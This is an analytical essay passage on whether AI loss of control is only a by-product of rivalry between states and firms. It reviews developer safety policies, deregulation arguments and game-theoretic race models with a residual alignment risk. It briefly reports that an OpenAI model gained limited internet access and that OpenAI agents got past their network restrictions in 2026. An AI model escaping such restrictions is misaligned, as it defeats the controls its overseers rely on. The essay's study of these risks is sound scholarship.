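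A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns against treating structural risk as a separate category beside accidents and misuse. The Uber crash was partly an accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence, but it also had structural causes. If "structural" describes a way of looking at any risk, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural. One can only ask how much the danger would fall if the incentives changed. This caution is useful for security scholars because rivalry can contribute to a disaster alongside other causes.

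Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the problem is harder between countries than within one. A government with competent regulators can make every car company install brakes and not remove them, but no authority can impose safety rules on governments in the same way. Robert Work, then a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States would hand lethal decisions to machines only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. If its adversaries reason the same way, a false report that one country has handed over these decisions could be enough to make the others do so too.

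### What developers write about less careful rivals

If competition lowers safety, the companies' own policies should show signs of it. In 2025 OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. The clause makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on those of its rivals, though it falls far short of a promise to match the least careful company.

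In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment had been in the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now lists what it would do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according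 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything.

These documents are the best direct evidence that fear of rivals leads to less safety work, since two leading developers describe how it affects them. Anthropic's description fits Jervis's stag hunt, in which a hunter wants the stag but doubts that the others will cooperate. The company has added commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are also following the industry-wide recommendations.

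But the documents tell us more about what the companies expect to do under pressure than about how much safety work they have given up. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The new policy also adds duties, including regular public reports on risk and review by outside experts. And a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for its own reasons would have good reason to blame its competitors. Arbel and Tokson suspect this, calling the race a "convenient alibi" for laboratories that neglect safety.

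### The race as an argument against regulation

Politicians also use the race to argue against safety rules. The Trump administration withdrew an order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information, and promised to cut red tape in its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it never became law. Supporters of the ban warned that China would win without it.

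The frankest statement comes from an order by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to build AI into a range of military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He explicitly accepted a risk of misalignment and gave fear of falling behind as the reason, which fits the state-centred explanation more closely than any other evidence.

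Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only under three assumptions: a lead gained by deregulating must last, regulation must slow innovation considerably, and the extra speed must help national security more than the oversight it replaces. Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by lowering safety would soon disappear while the danger remained. If every country reasons this way, each gives up its safeguards and none ends up ahead.

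The second assumption is harder to dismiss than the first. Abiri cites evidence that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards encouraged carmakers to innovate, so some safety rules may well pay for themselves. But if all of them did, companies would need little persuading to follow them, and OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring costs suggests that some safety work is a real sacrifice.

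Abiri also argues that the China argument against regulation survives because it serves powerful interests: technology companies prefer to avoid oversight, and politicians like a simple story. If so, the talk of China is at least partly a pretext, and removing the fear might not bring the rules back. Companies also don't always use the race to argue against oversight. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and announced its support for four California bills, one of them on independent safety assessments.

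### Companies that slowed down

The events of 2026 also include evidence against this effect. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its training and rewriting its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. Altman also said that getting safety right was more important than any company's momentum. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet.

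Between these dates, OpenAI made a decision that probably cost more. It gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

OpenAI slowed down alone three times in two months, which contradicts a simple version of the race argument, in which competition makes this impossible. Anthropic did not join the August pause, telling Axios that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. OpenAI therefore gave up some time while a close rival carried on, which is self-defeating according to Anthropic's policy.

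Defenders of the race argument can reasonably reply that the argument requires only that competitors do less safety work than they would jointly choose, which could still be quite a lot. The pauses were short. The first covered only some of the work, and Altman said that it would affect later releases but that new models would still arrive soon. A developer whose agents misbehave also bears part of the harm itself, through lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, and even a selfish company would take care to avoid that part. The race argument would be weakened more if a company accepted a long delay to prevent a danger that fell mainly on others.

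The leading companies signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which The Next Web describes as urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. A company that only wanted to win would have little reason to sign. The letter fits a Stag Hunt, in which everyone would prefer to go slowly together. However, signing a letter requires little of a company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic continued development.

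### Do armed forces want weapons they cannot trust?

Another objection is that rivalry should push states towards safer AI, since no general wants a weapon that might turn on its own side, and the side whose systems work will win. Scharre takes this seriously. Armed forces want control over their own troops and machines, and they often demand equipment that is tougher than its civilian equivalent, even when this makes it heavier or slower.

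Scharre still has several reasons for doubt. Armed forces tolerate a high rate of accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Four Osprey aircraft crashed during development, killing 30 people, and the programme continued. Officials also tend to underestimate the risks of new equipment, because nobody knows a machine's accident rate until people have used it for some time. Slow bureaucracy offers no protection either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from idea to first operational deployment, yet production began before its first test flight.

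The desire for reliable weapons probably does limit haste in peacetime, when commanders have time to wait. Scharre expects this restraint to weaken in war. It also protects only against faults that people can see. A commander has reason to reject a system that fails in exercises, but has no such reason to reject one that performs perfectly in exercises and would behave differently if it could escape control.

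### Is China racing?

American arguments about the race nearly always name China as the rival. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Several scholars doubt this account. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) contrasts the rhetoric of the AI race with the reality, and Abiri lists it among works that challenge the idea of an arms race with a single winner.

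The dispute is confusing because "racing" can mean several things. China certainly competes in AI. Abiri cites research arguing that Beijing used its crackdown on internet companies to push them towards core technologies, including AI. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. But a country that copies the leader's work behaves differently from one trying to reach superintelligence first. A follower gains most when the leader hurries, and may have little wish to take the biggest risks itself. Quick imitation is therefore weak evidence that China is in the kind of race Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

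American fear can lead to American haste whether or not China is racing, but the remedy depends on whether it is. If both countries are trying to reach superintelligence first, they need an agreement that each can verify. If one is racing only because it wrongly believes the other is, better intelligence and calmer language might solve much of the problem. For this reason, Scharre advises governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race.

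Arbel and Tokson argue that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling, because heavy American investment looks aggressive to China, and China's response then confirms what American officials had assumed. A sceptic who was right in 2025 that China was not racing could therefore be wrong a few years later because China's behaviour had changed.

### States or firms

Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns companies. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the firms building the most advanced AI seek profit and mostly do not make weapons. When OpenAI and Anthropic write about less careful competitors, they mean other developers, some of which have offices in the same city. Uber's engineers worried about other car companies and their own boss.

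Companies can race to the bottom, and their haste can endanger others as much as a state's can. But they are not in a security dilemma in Jervis's sense. A firm that falls behind may lose its customers or go bankrupt, but it does not risk invasion. More importantly, two American companies have an authority above them. Congress could require both to do the same safety work, so that neither lost ground to the other by doing it. If their rivalry is dangerous, that must be partly because the government has not acted.

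A defender of the state-centred view can argue that the government holds back from regulating AI companies because it fears that rules would slow American companies down and let China win. On this view, rivalry between states leaves the rivalry between firms unregulated, so international anarchy shapes what happens in a San Francisco laboratory even if nobody there thinks about China. Hegseth's order and the campaign against US states' AI laws both fit this argument, which seems to be the best case for a state-centred explanation.

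If China had no AI industry, American companies would presumably still compete for customers and investors, and some would still cut corners. Arbel and Tokson expect ordinary competitive pressure to continue without the talk of a race, but they think policy could then give developers time for tests and safeguards, if only to avoid liability. That improvement counts in favour of the state-centred view. But governments have often been slow to regulate profitable industries that had no foreign rival to fear. If Abiri is right that deregulation serves domestic interests, removing China would weaken one argument against safety rules, but the people who make that argument would be as influential as before.

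## What models of an AI race assume about misalignment

Company policies and past weapons programmes show that rivals sometimes cut corners, but not how much safer AI would be without the rivalry, because nobody can watch developers build the same technology both with and without it. Game theorists can make that comparison with models. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, work out what sensible competitors would choose, and then change one condition at a time.

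The results of AI race models depend on whether they assume that a developer that does everything it can for safety is certain to keep control of its AI. If it isn't, some danger remains no matter how well states and companies cooperate. Most of the leading models set this danger, called the residual alignment risk, to zero.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. The rules are short:

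- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that AI matters.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
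- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Going from no precautions to total safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If *µ* is large, differences in capability usually outweigh that point, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. If *µ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, so whichever takes the fewest precautions wins, and all of them end up taking none.

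Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The reasoning is easiest to follow when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. The teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The loss comes from an extra chance *ε* of ruining a victory the team would have had anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

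If each team knows only its own capability *x*, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If all teams know one another's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore lowers its safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile, at *s* = Δ/*e*.

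| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) |

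With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Their own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Lower enmity reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

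Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is high, knowing every team's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only their own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will skimp on safety. When enmity and *µ* are both low, knowing every team's capability can be safer.

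Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little. These recommendations follow from the model's rules. The rules also imply that a lone team, with nobody to beat, would choose *s* = 1 and never cause a disaster, though they did not set out to prove this. They openly leave aside how to build an AI with values compatible with ours and assume that danger rises as teams skimp on safety, so competition is the only source of danger in the model by construction.

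### Adding luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker performer win sometimes, because real research involves luck. Two states choose their safety levels as before, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99 percent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

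More decisive races are usually more dangerous because each cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more. Decisiveness also determines whether information is harmful. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, open information is safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The earlier warning about information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead is enough to win.

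Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate how secrecy can feed a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet Union did not let anyone check. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case does not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate it.

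In a further version, the loser can also cause disasters, for example through its own failed tests. Each state then receives less of the benefit of its own care, which is the race externality, so it takes less care. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's and enmity is total, the safety level in the no-information case can fall by half.

The chance of disaster is again 1 − *s*, so full effort eliminates it. According to a footnote, even very strict measures might leave some risk. It cites a study that found about one accidental infection per 100 person-years of full-time work in high-security laboratories. The equations don't include this remaining risk.

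### Waiting until the technology is safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the race. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which may rise by one step each period. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable AI system it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The weaker system is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

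Stafford and colleagues find that safer technology can lead to more disasters, an effect they call risk compensation. In an example with low enmity, both states at first hold back if deploying the most capable version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent. If the risk is below about 17 percent, they always deploy the most capable version they have. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying their most capable version and have no riskier option to switch to.

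They also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. States that are level have a fair chance of winning without taking risks with safety, and a state that is hopelessly behind gives up. The state most tempted to take those risks is some way behind but could still win by taking them. It does so if it greatly fears losing and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of success. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. Higher enmity never lowers the risk in this model, and it often raises it.

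In the main version of the model, a state at the top knowledge level cannot cause a disaster, so any state that waits long enough will end up with a safe technology. Stafford and colleagues recognize that this assumption gives states an extra reason to wait, and they drop it in an extension. There, deploying the most capable version of the technology is as risky at the top level as at the others, and they report largely similar results. Of these deployment models, this extension comes closest to including a residual risk. But the disasters they mainly have in mind are accidental nuclear wars and weapons that fall into the wrong hands, so this risk has no particular connection with misalignment.

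### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The remaining models reduce the race to a single choice between restraint and haste. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the dangers this creates, including loss of control.

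Accelerating alone is worth an extra (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, which makes the extra 16. With *c* = 10, each country gets 60 if both keep to the baseline. A country that accelerates alone gets 66 and leaves the other with 34, so both accelerate and each gets 50. With *c* = 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

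Repeating the choice can make restraint easier. Suppose AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the simplest repeated version, restraint is stable if the baseline pace earns sufficiently more per round than breaking away does. The difference must be at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times the net gain from accelerating alone, which is 6 in the example with *c* = 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the difference must be at least about 0.7. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be at least 6. Agreements therefore become harder to keep as AGI seems closer.

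Abraham and colleagues want to help policymakers separate the risks of the technology itself from those that better incentives could remove, but their model cannot really do this. They describe AGI developed at the baseline pace as having "lower risks", yet their equations include a catastrophic cost only if somebody accelerates. They also assume that one of the countries will certainly build AGI. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds the possibility of sabotage. In its one-shot game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other.

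*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. If so, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. An advantage over every other military would also probably require a very sudden jump in ability, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. The paper concludes that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only for fear that the other will.

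Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for Jervis's Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. This is why they argue that inspections need not be perfect, and they add that the huge data centres required would be hard to hide.

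Their conclusion depends on how they value winning. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues is therefore about how good winning would be after subtracting the dangers, including the residual alignment risk.

### What a remainder does to the numbers

Let *s* be safety effort and *r* the residual alignment risk. A developer keeps control with probability *s*(1 − *r*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*(1 − *r*). Suppose competition holds *s* down to 0.6, the figure Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives for two teams with full enmity, no information and *µ* = 1.2.

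If *r* is 0, the race carries a risk of 0.40, and ending it (*s* = 1) removes the whole of that risk. If *r* is 0.3, the race carries a risk of 0.58, and ending it lowers the risk to 0.30. The race is as fierce as before and the developers are no more careless, but ending it now removes slightly less than half of the danger. These numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything, and other values of *r* give very different pictures:

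| Residual risk r | Risk during the race (s = 0.6) | Risk after the race ends (s = 1) | Share of the danger removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | All |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 88 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 48 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 9 percent |

Security scholars can ignore *r* without much error if it is small, but a model that sets *r* to zero is not evidence that it is small. Such a model therefore cannot support the claim that loss of control is merely a by-product of rivalry, because that claim is one of its assumptions.

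A defender of these models can answer that *r* is not fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. If ending the race gave researchers enough time to reduce *r* from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk would fall from 0.58 to 0.10, so the race would account for most of the danger.

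This reply is good and probably holds to some extent. But it assumes that extra time would help solve the alignment problem, which is a claim about AI and not about states. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the difficulty of the problem as open and hotly disputed, partly because there can be no decisive evidence until sufficiently capable systems exist. The reply also assumes that a developer without rivals would use the extra time for safety, and the history of NASA and of military procurement gives some reason to doubt that.

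### Whether competitors would behave differently

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even a large residual risk *r* has no effect on the level of safety *s* that each team chooses. It reduces the value of a team's own success and of a rival's success in the same proportion, so the gain and the loss from cutting safety shrink together. The chance of disaster becomes *r* plus (1 − *r*) times what it would be without the residual risk. The same is true of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

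*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, the size of a catastrophe that both sides would share does not affect when they move, so making it larger does not deter them. If that is right, developers' eagerness does not show that they think the technical problem is easy, because they might race just as hard if they thought it was very difficult.

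A constant remainder doesn't change the order of the models' results, so if five teams were more dangerous than two, they still are. It only makes the differences smaller. In the two-team case above with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, full information raised the risk from 0.33 to 0.42. With *r* = 0.3, the risk rises from 0.53 to 0.59.

The risk of losing control that remains at full safety effort affects behaviour if the competitors disagree about it. Suppose two teams have no enmity, but each puts this risk at 10% for its own AI and 40% for the other's. Each then values its own victory at 0.9 and the other's at 0.6, so it may give up some safety to win. Doubts about a rival's competence therefore have much the same effect as enmity. Such disagreement is likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably differ about what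 is safe.

Competitors also behave differently if they can choose not to build the technology. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it put the chance of losing control at 30 percent, it would hold back, even if China and its fears about China were unchanged.

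### How the advice would change

| Model | Risk at full caution | Can everyone leave the technology unbuilt? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Zero | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Zero | No |
| Stafford and colleagues, main version | Zero at the top knowledge level | For a time, but somebody builds it once it is safe |
| Stafford and colleagues, extension | Above zero for the most capable version | Yes |
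| Abraham and colleagues | No catastrophic cost if neither country accelerates | No |
| Katzke and Futerman | Above zero if anyone builds, size left open | Yes |

If a single merged project would still lose control with probability *r* despite making every safety effort, Armstrong and colleagues' advice to build trust and merge projects would be sound but incomplete. The project's members would also need a rule for when to go ahead. If they valued a world without the technology at 0.8, on a scale where success is 1 and disaster is 0, they should build only if *r* was below 0.2. The original model gives them no reason to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a future version in which a state might do best to stay out of the race because racing is costly, and a residual risk would be another reason to stay out.

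Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the United States and China to verify that both are keeping to the baseline pace. If even that pace caused catastrophic harm, and AGI was certain to arrive, the harm would be the same whatever the countries did, so it would not alter their choices. They could then keep their agreement and still face disaster. Inspectors would have to check each country's evidence that its system was safe, as well as its pace.

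Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until they have a large one, so as not to tempt states into deploying early. This advice is most attractive if a safe version of the AI will eventually be available. If not, waiting is less useful, and it may be better to follow their other suggestion of making a less powerful version safer and encouraging states to use that instead.

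Katzke and Futerman already allow for a remaining risk of losing control, *r*, but their argument runs into difficulty if that risk shrinks. Suppose that a state values winning with a controlled superintelligence at 12, losing control at 0, and joint restraint at 10, as before. Racing alone is then worth 12(1 − *r*), which is less than 10 as long as *r* is above about 17 percent. If alignment research brought *r* below that level, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would be tempted to break an agreement it had previously wanted to keep. The danger of war and the concentration of power at home might still persuade states to keep the agreement. But fear of losing control would no longer be enough, and they would need much stricter verification just as the technology was becoming safer.

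## The claim that misalignment is only a by-product of state behaviour

A security scholar could accept that aligning AI may be very hard and still see no reason to change security theory. Engineers would work on alignment, and political scientists would continue to explain why governments and companies build dangerous systems before that work is finished. The by-product claim goes further, holding that the behaviour of states fully explains loss of control, so security theory does not need a separate account of it.

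### The argument

The claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every path to loss of control runs through human decisions to build an AI system, deploy it or hurry.
2. The interests and fears of states explain those decisions.
3. Loss of control therefore adds no cause that a theory of states lacks.

The claim that misalignment is only a by-product of state behaviour is easily confused with two weaker positions. One is that rivalry between states makes loss of control more likely, which Hegseth's order and the companies' own policies support. The other is that scholars may leave alignment out to study something else. Kenneth Waltz, who founded the state-centred school of theory called neorealism, defended this kind of omission in a 1988 article, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. Waltz wrote that everything in the real world affects everything else, but "theory isolates one realm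 from all others in order to deal with it intellectually." A scholar who leaves out alignment for this reason still accepts that it is a separate problem, which is incompatible with the by-product claim.

### The case for the claim

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that talk of superintelligence distracts from the real dangers of AI, which have much more to do with "normal organizations and politics". Commanders may expect too much of AI and start long wars that it fails to win. Officers may come to depend on it and lose the ability to think for themselves, and investors may panic when the profits don't arrive. Political scientists already know a good deal about these problems. Lindsay also points out that AI companies and defence contractors can profit from frightening people about superintelligence as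 well as from promising them paradise.

This claim rests on a view of what machines are. Lindsay accepts that AI can fill gaps in data and that automated weapons can act on the results. But he thinks that judgment, which includes goals and values, is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age, and that computers have no stake in anything. If that is right, an AI system cannot be a separate source of goals, and whatever it does can be traced back to people.

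The political scientist James Fearon supports the claim in a different way, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon complains that debates about AGI often resemble Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people may assume that AI has any power physics allows, no defence is good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. He argues that a useful discussion has to start from what even a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do.

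Fearon suggests several limits on what a superintelligence could do. It could not predict which way an army will attack if its general privately flips a coin to decide. It could not predict whether a war will break out in a given year, because too many small, invisible events affect the outcome. A brilliant design for a drone swarm would be useless until people had built factories, settled thousands of details and retrained an army, with different departments wanting different things at every step. On this view, even a superintelligence would need organizations to get much done, and political scientists study organizations.

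The chapter's main argument is that AGI would not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at nearly the same moment, without having rehearsed the whole operation. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and Fearon doubts that American AGI would change this. If he is right, much of the fear that drives the AI race is mistaken. Correcting that mistake would slow the race, and fewer developers would release systems they didn't understand.

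Neither Fearon nor Karl Mueller makes the by-product claim in full, and both leave open the question it tries to settle. Fearon discusses a list of five security problems that AGI might cause, and says he does "not have considered views" on one of them, the appearance of artificial entities with their own agency. In the same collection, Mueller, who writes about preventing attacks on AI projects, sets aside AI that starts wars by itself as unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

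A defender can also point out that scholars have centuries of evidence about rivalry between states and decades of evidence about how organizations fail, while the evidence about AI systems with the wrong goals comes from experiments and a small number of recent incidents. The defender can add that the claim is simpler, because it explains nuclear, biological and AI dangers by the same few causes, and that it identifies causes that governments can act on. Governments can negotiate with rivals, inspect data centres and fine careless companies, but they cannot solve alignment by ordering someone to do it.

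The point about evidence is the strongest of these arguments. Simplicity helps only in choosing between theories that explain the facts equally well. The policy advantage is smaller than it looks, since governments can also pay for alignment research and demand proof of safety before a company trains a large model.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

In November 2025 Lindsay put the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He used AGI to mean a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area. No such system existed in December 2026, and the best models still failed at some things people find easy, so nothing has refuted the forecast.

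However, it looks far too confident. AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lindsay called it "a big if" whether AI could take over its own development. People still direct that work, but AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of the research. Miles Brundage's forecast in the RAND collection, that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, looks more accurate so far, though it is also unresolved.

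A forecast that something has almost no chance of happening in the next fifteen years needs a reason why it cannot happen, and Lindsay's is that computers don't care about anything. But the OpenAI agents that got past their network restrictions in the summer of 2026 did not need to care about anything to do so. His warning of a financial crash is harder to judge because he allowed a few years for it. By December 2026, the crash had not come and investment was still growing.

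Fearon's argument has held up well, partly because he did not tie it to dates and used "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence. He expected AI to do best on well-defined problems, and it has made some of its most striking advances in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Nothing in 2026 suggested that anyone could disarm a nuclear power. But the limits he describes mostly concern conquest and coercion. A company could lose control of an AI system long before any system could defeat a nuclear state, so a scholar can agree with everything in the chapter and still worry about misalignment.

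### What permits an outcome and what brings it about

Waltz's distinction between permissive and efficient causes helps to test the by-product claim. *Man, the State and War* (1959) sorts explanations of war into three kinds, based on human nature, the way particular states are organized, or anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy is a permissive cause. In Waltz's words, "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them." An efficient cause, such as a decision by a particular government, brings about a particular war. Humphreys and Suganami (2015), in *Questioning Kenneth N. Waltz (1924-2013)*, describe this as the difference between what makes war recur and what makes a given war break out.

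Permissive causes are important because they explain how people can produce a terrible outcome that none of them wants. Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, traces this side of Waltz's thought to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who believed that people were naturally peaceable and that their circumstances set them against each other. The by-product claim is appealing largely for the same reason. It explains how developers who would all rather be careful can end up being reckless, without assuming that any of them is malicious.

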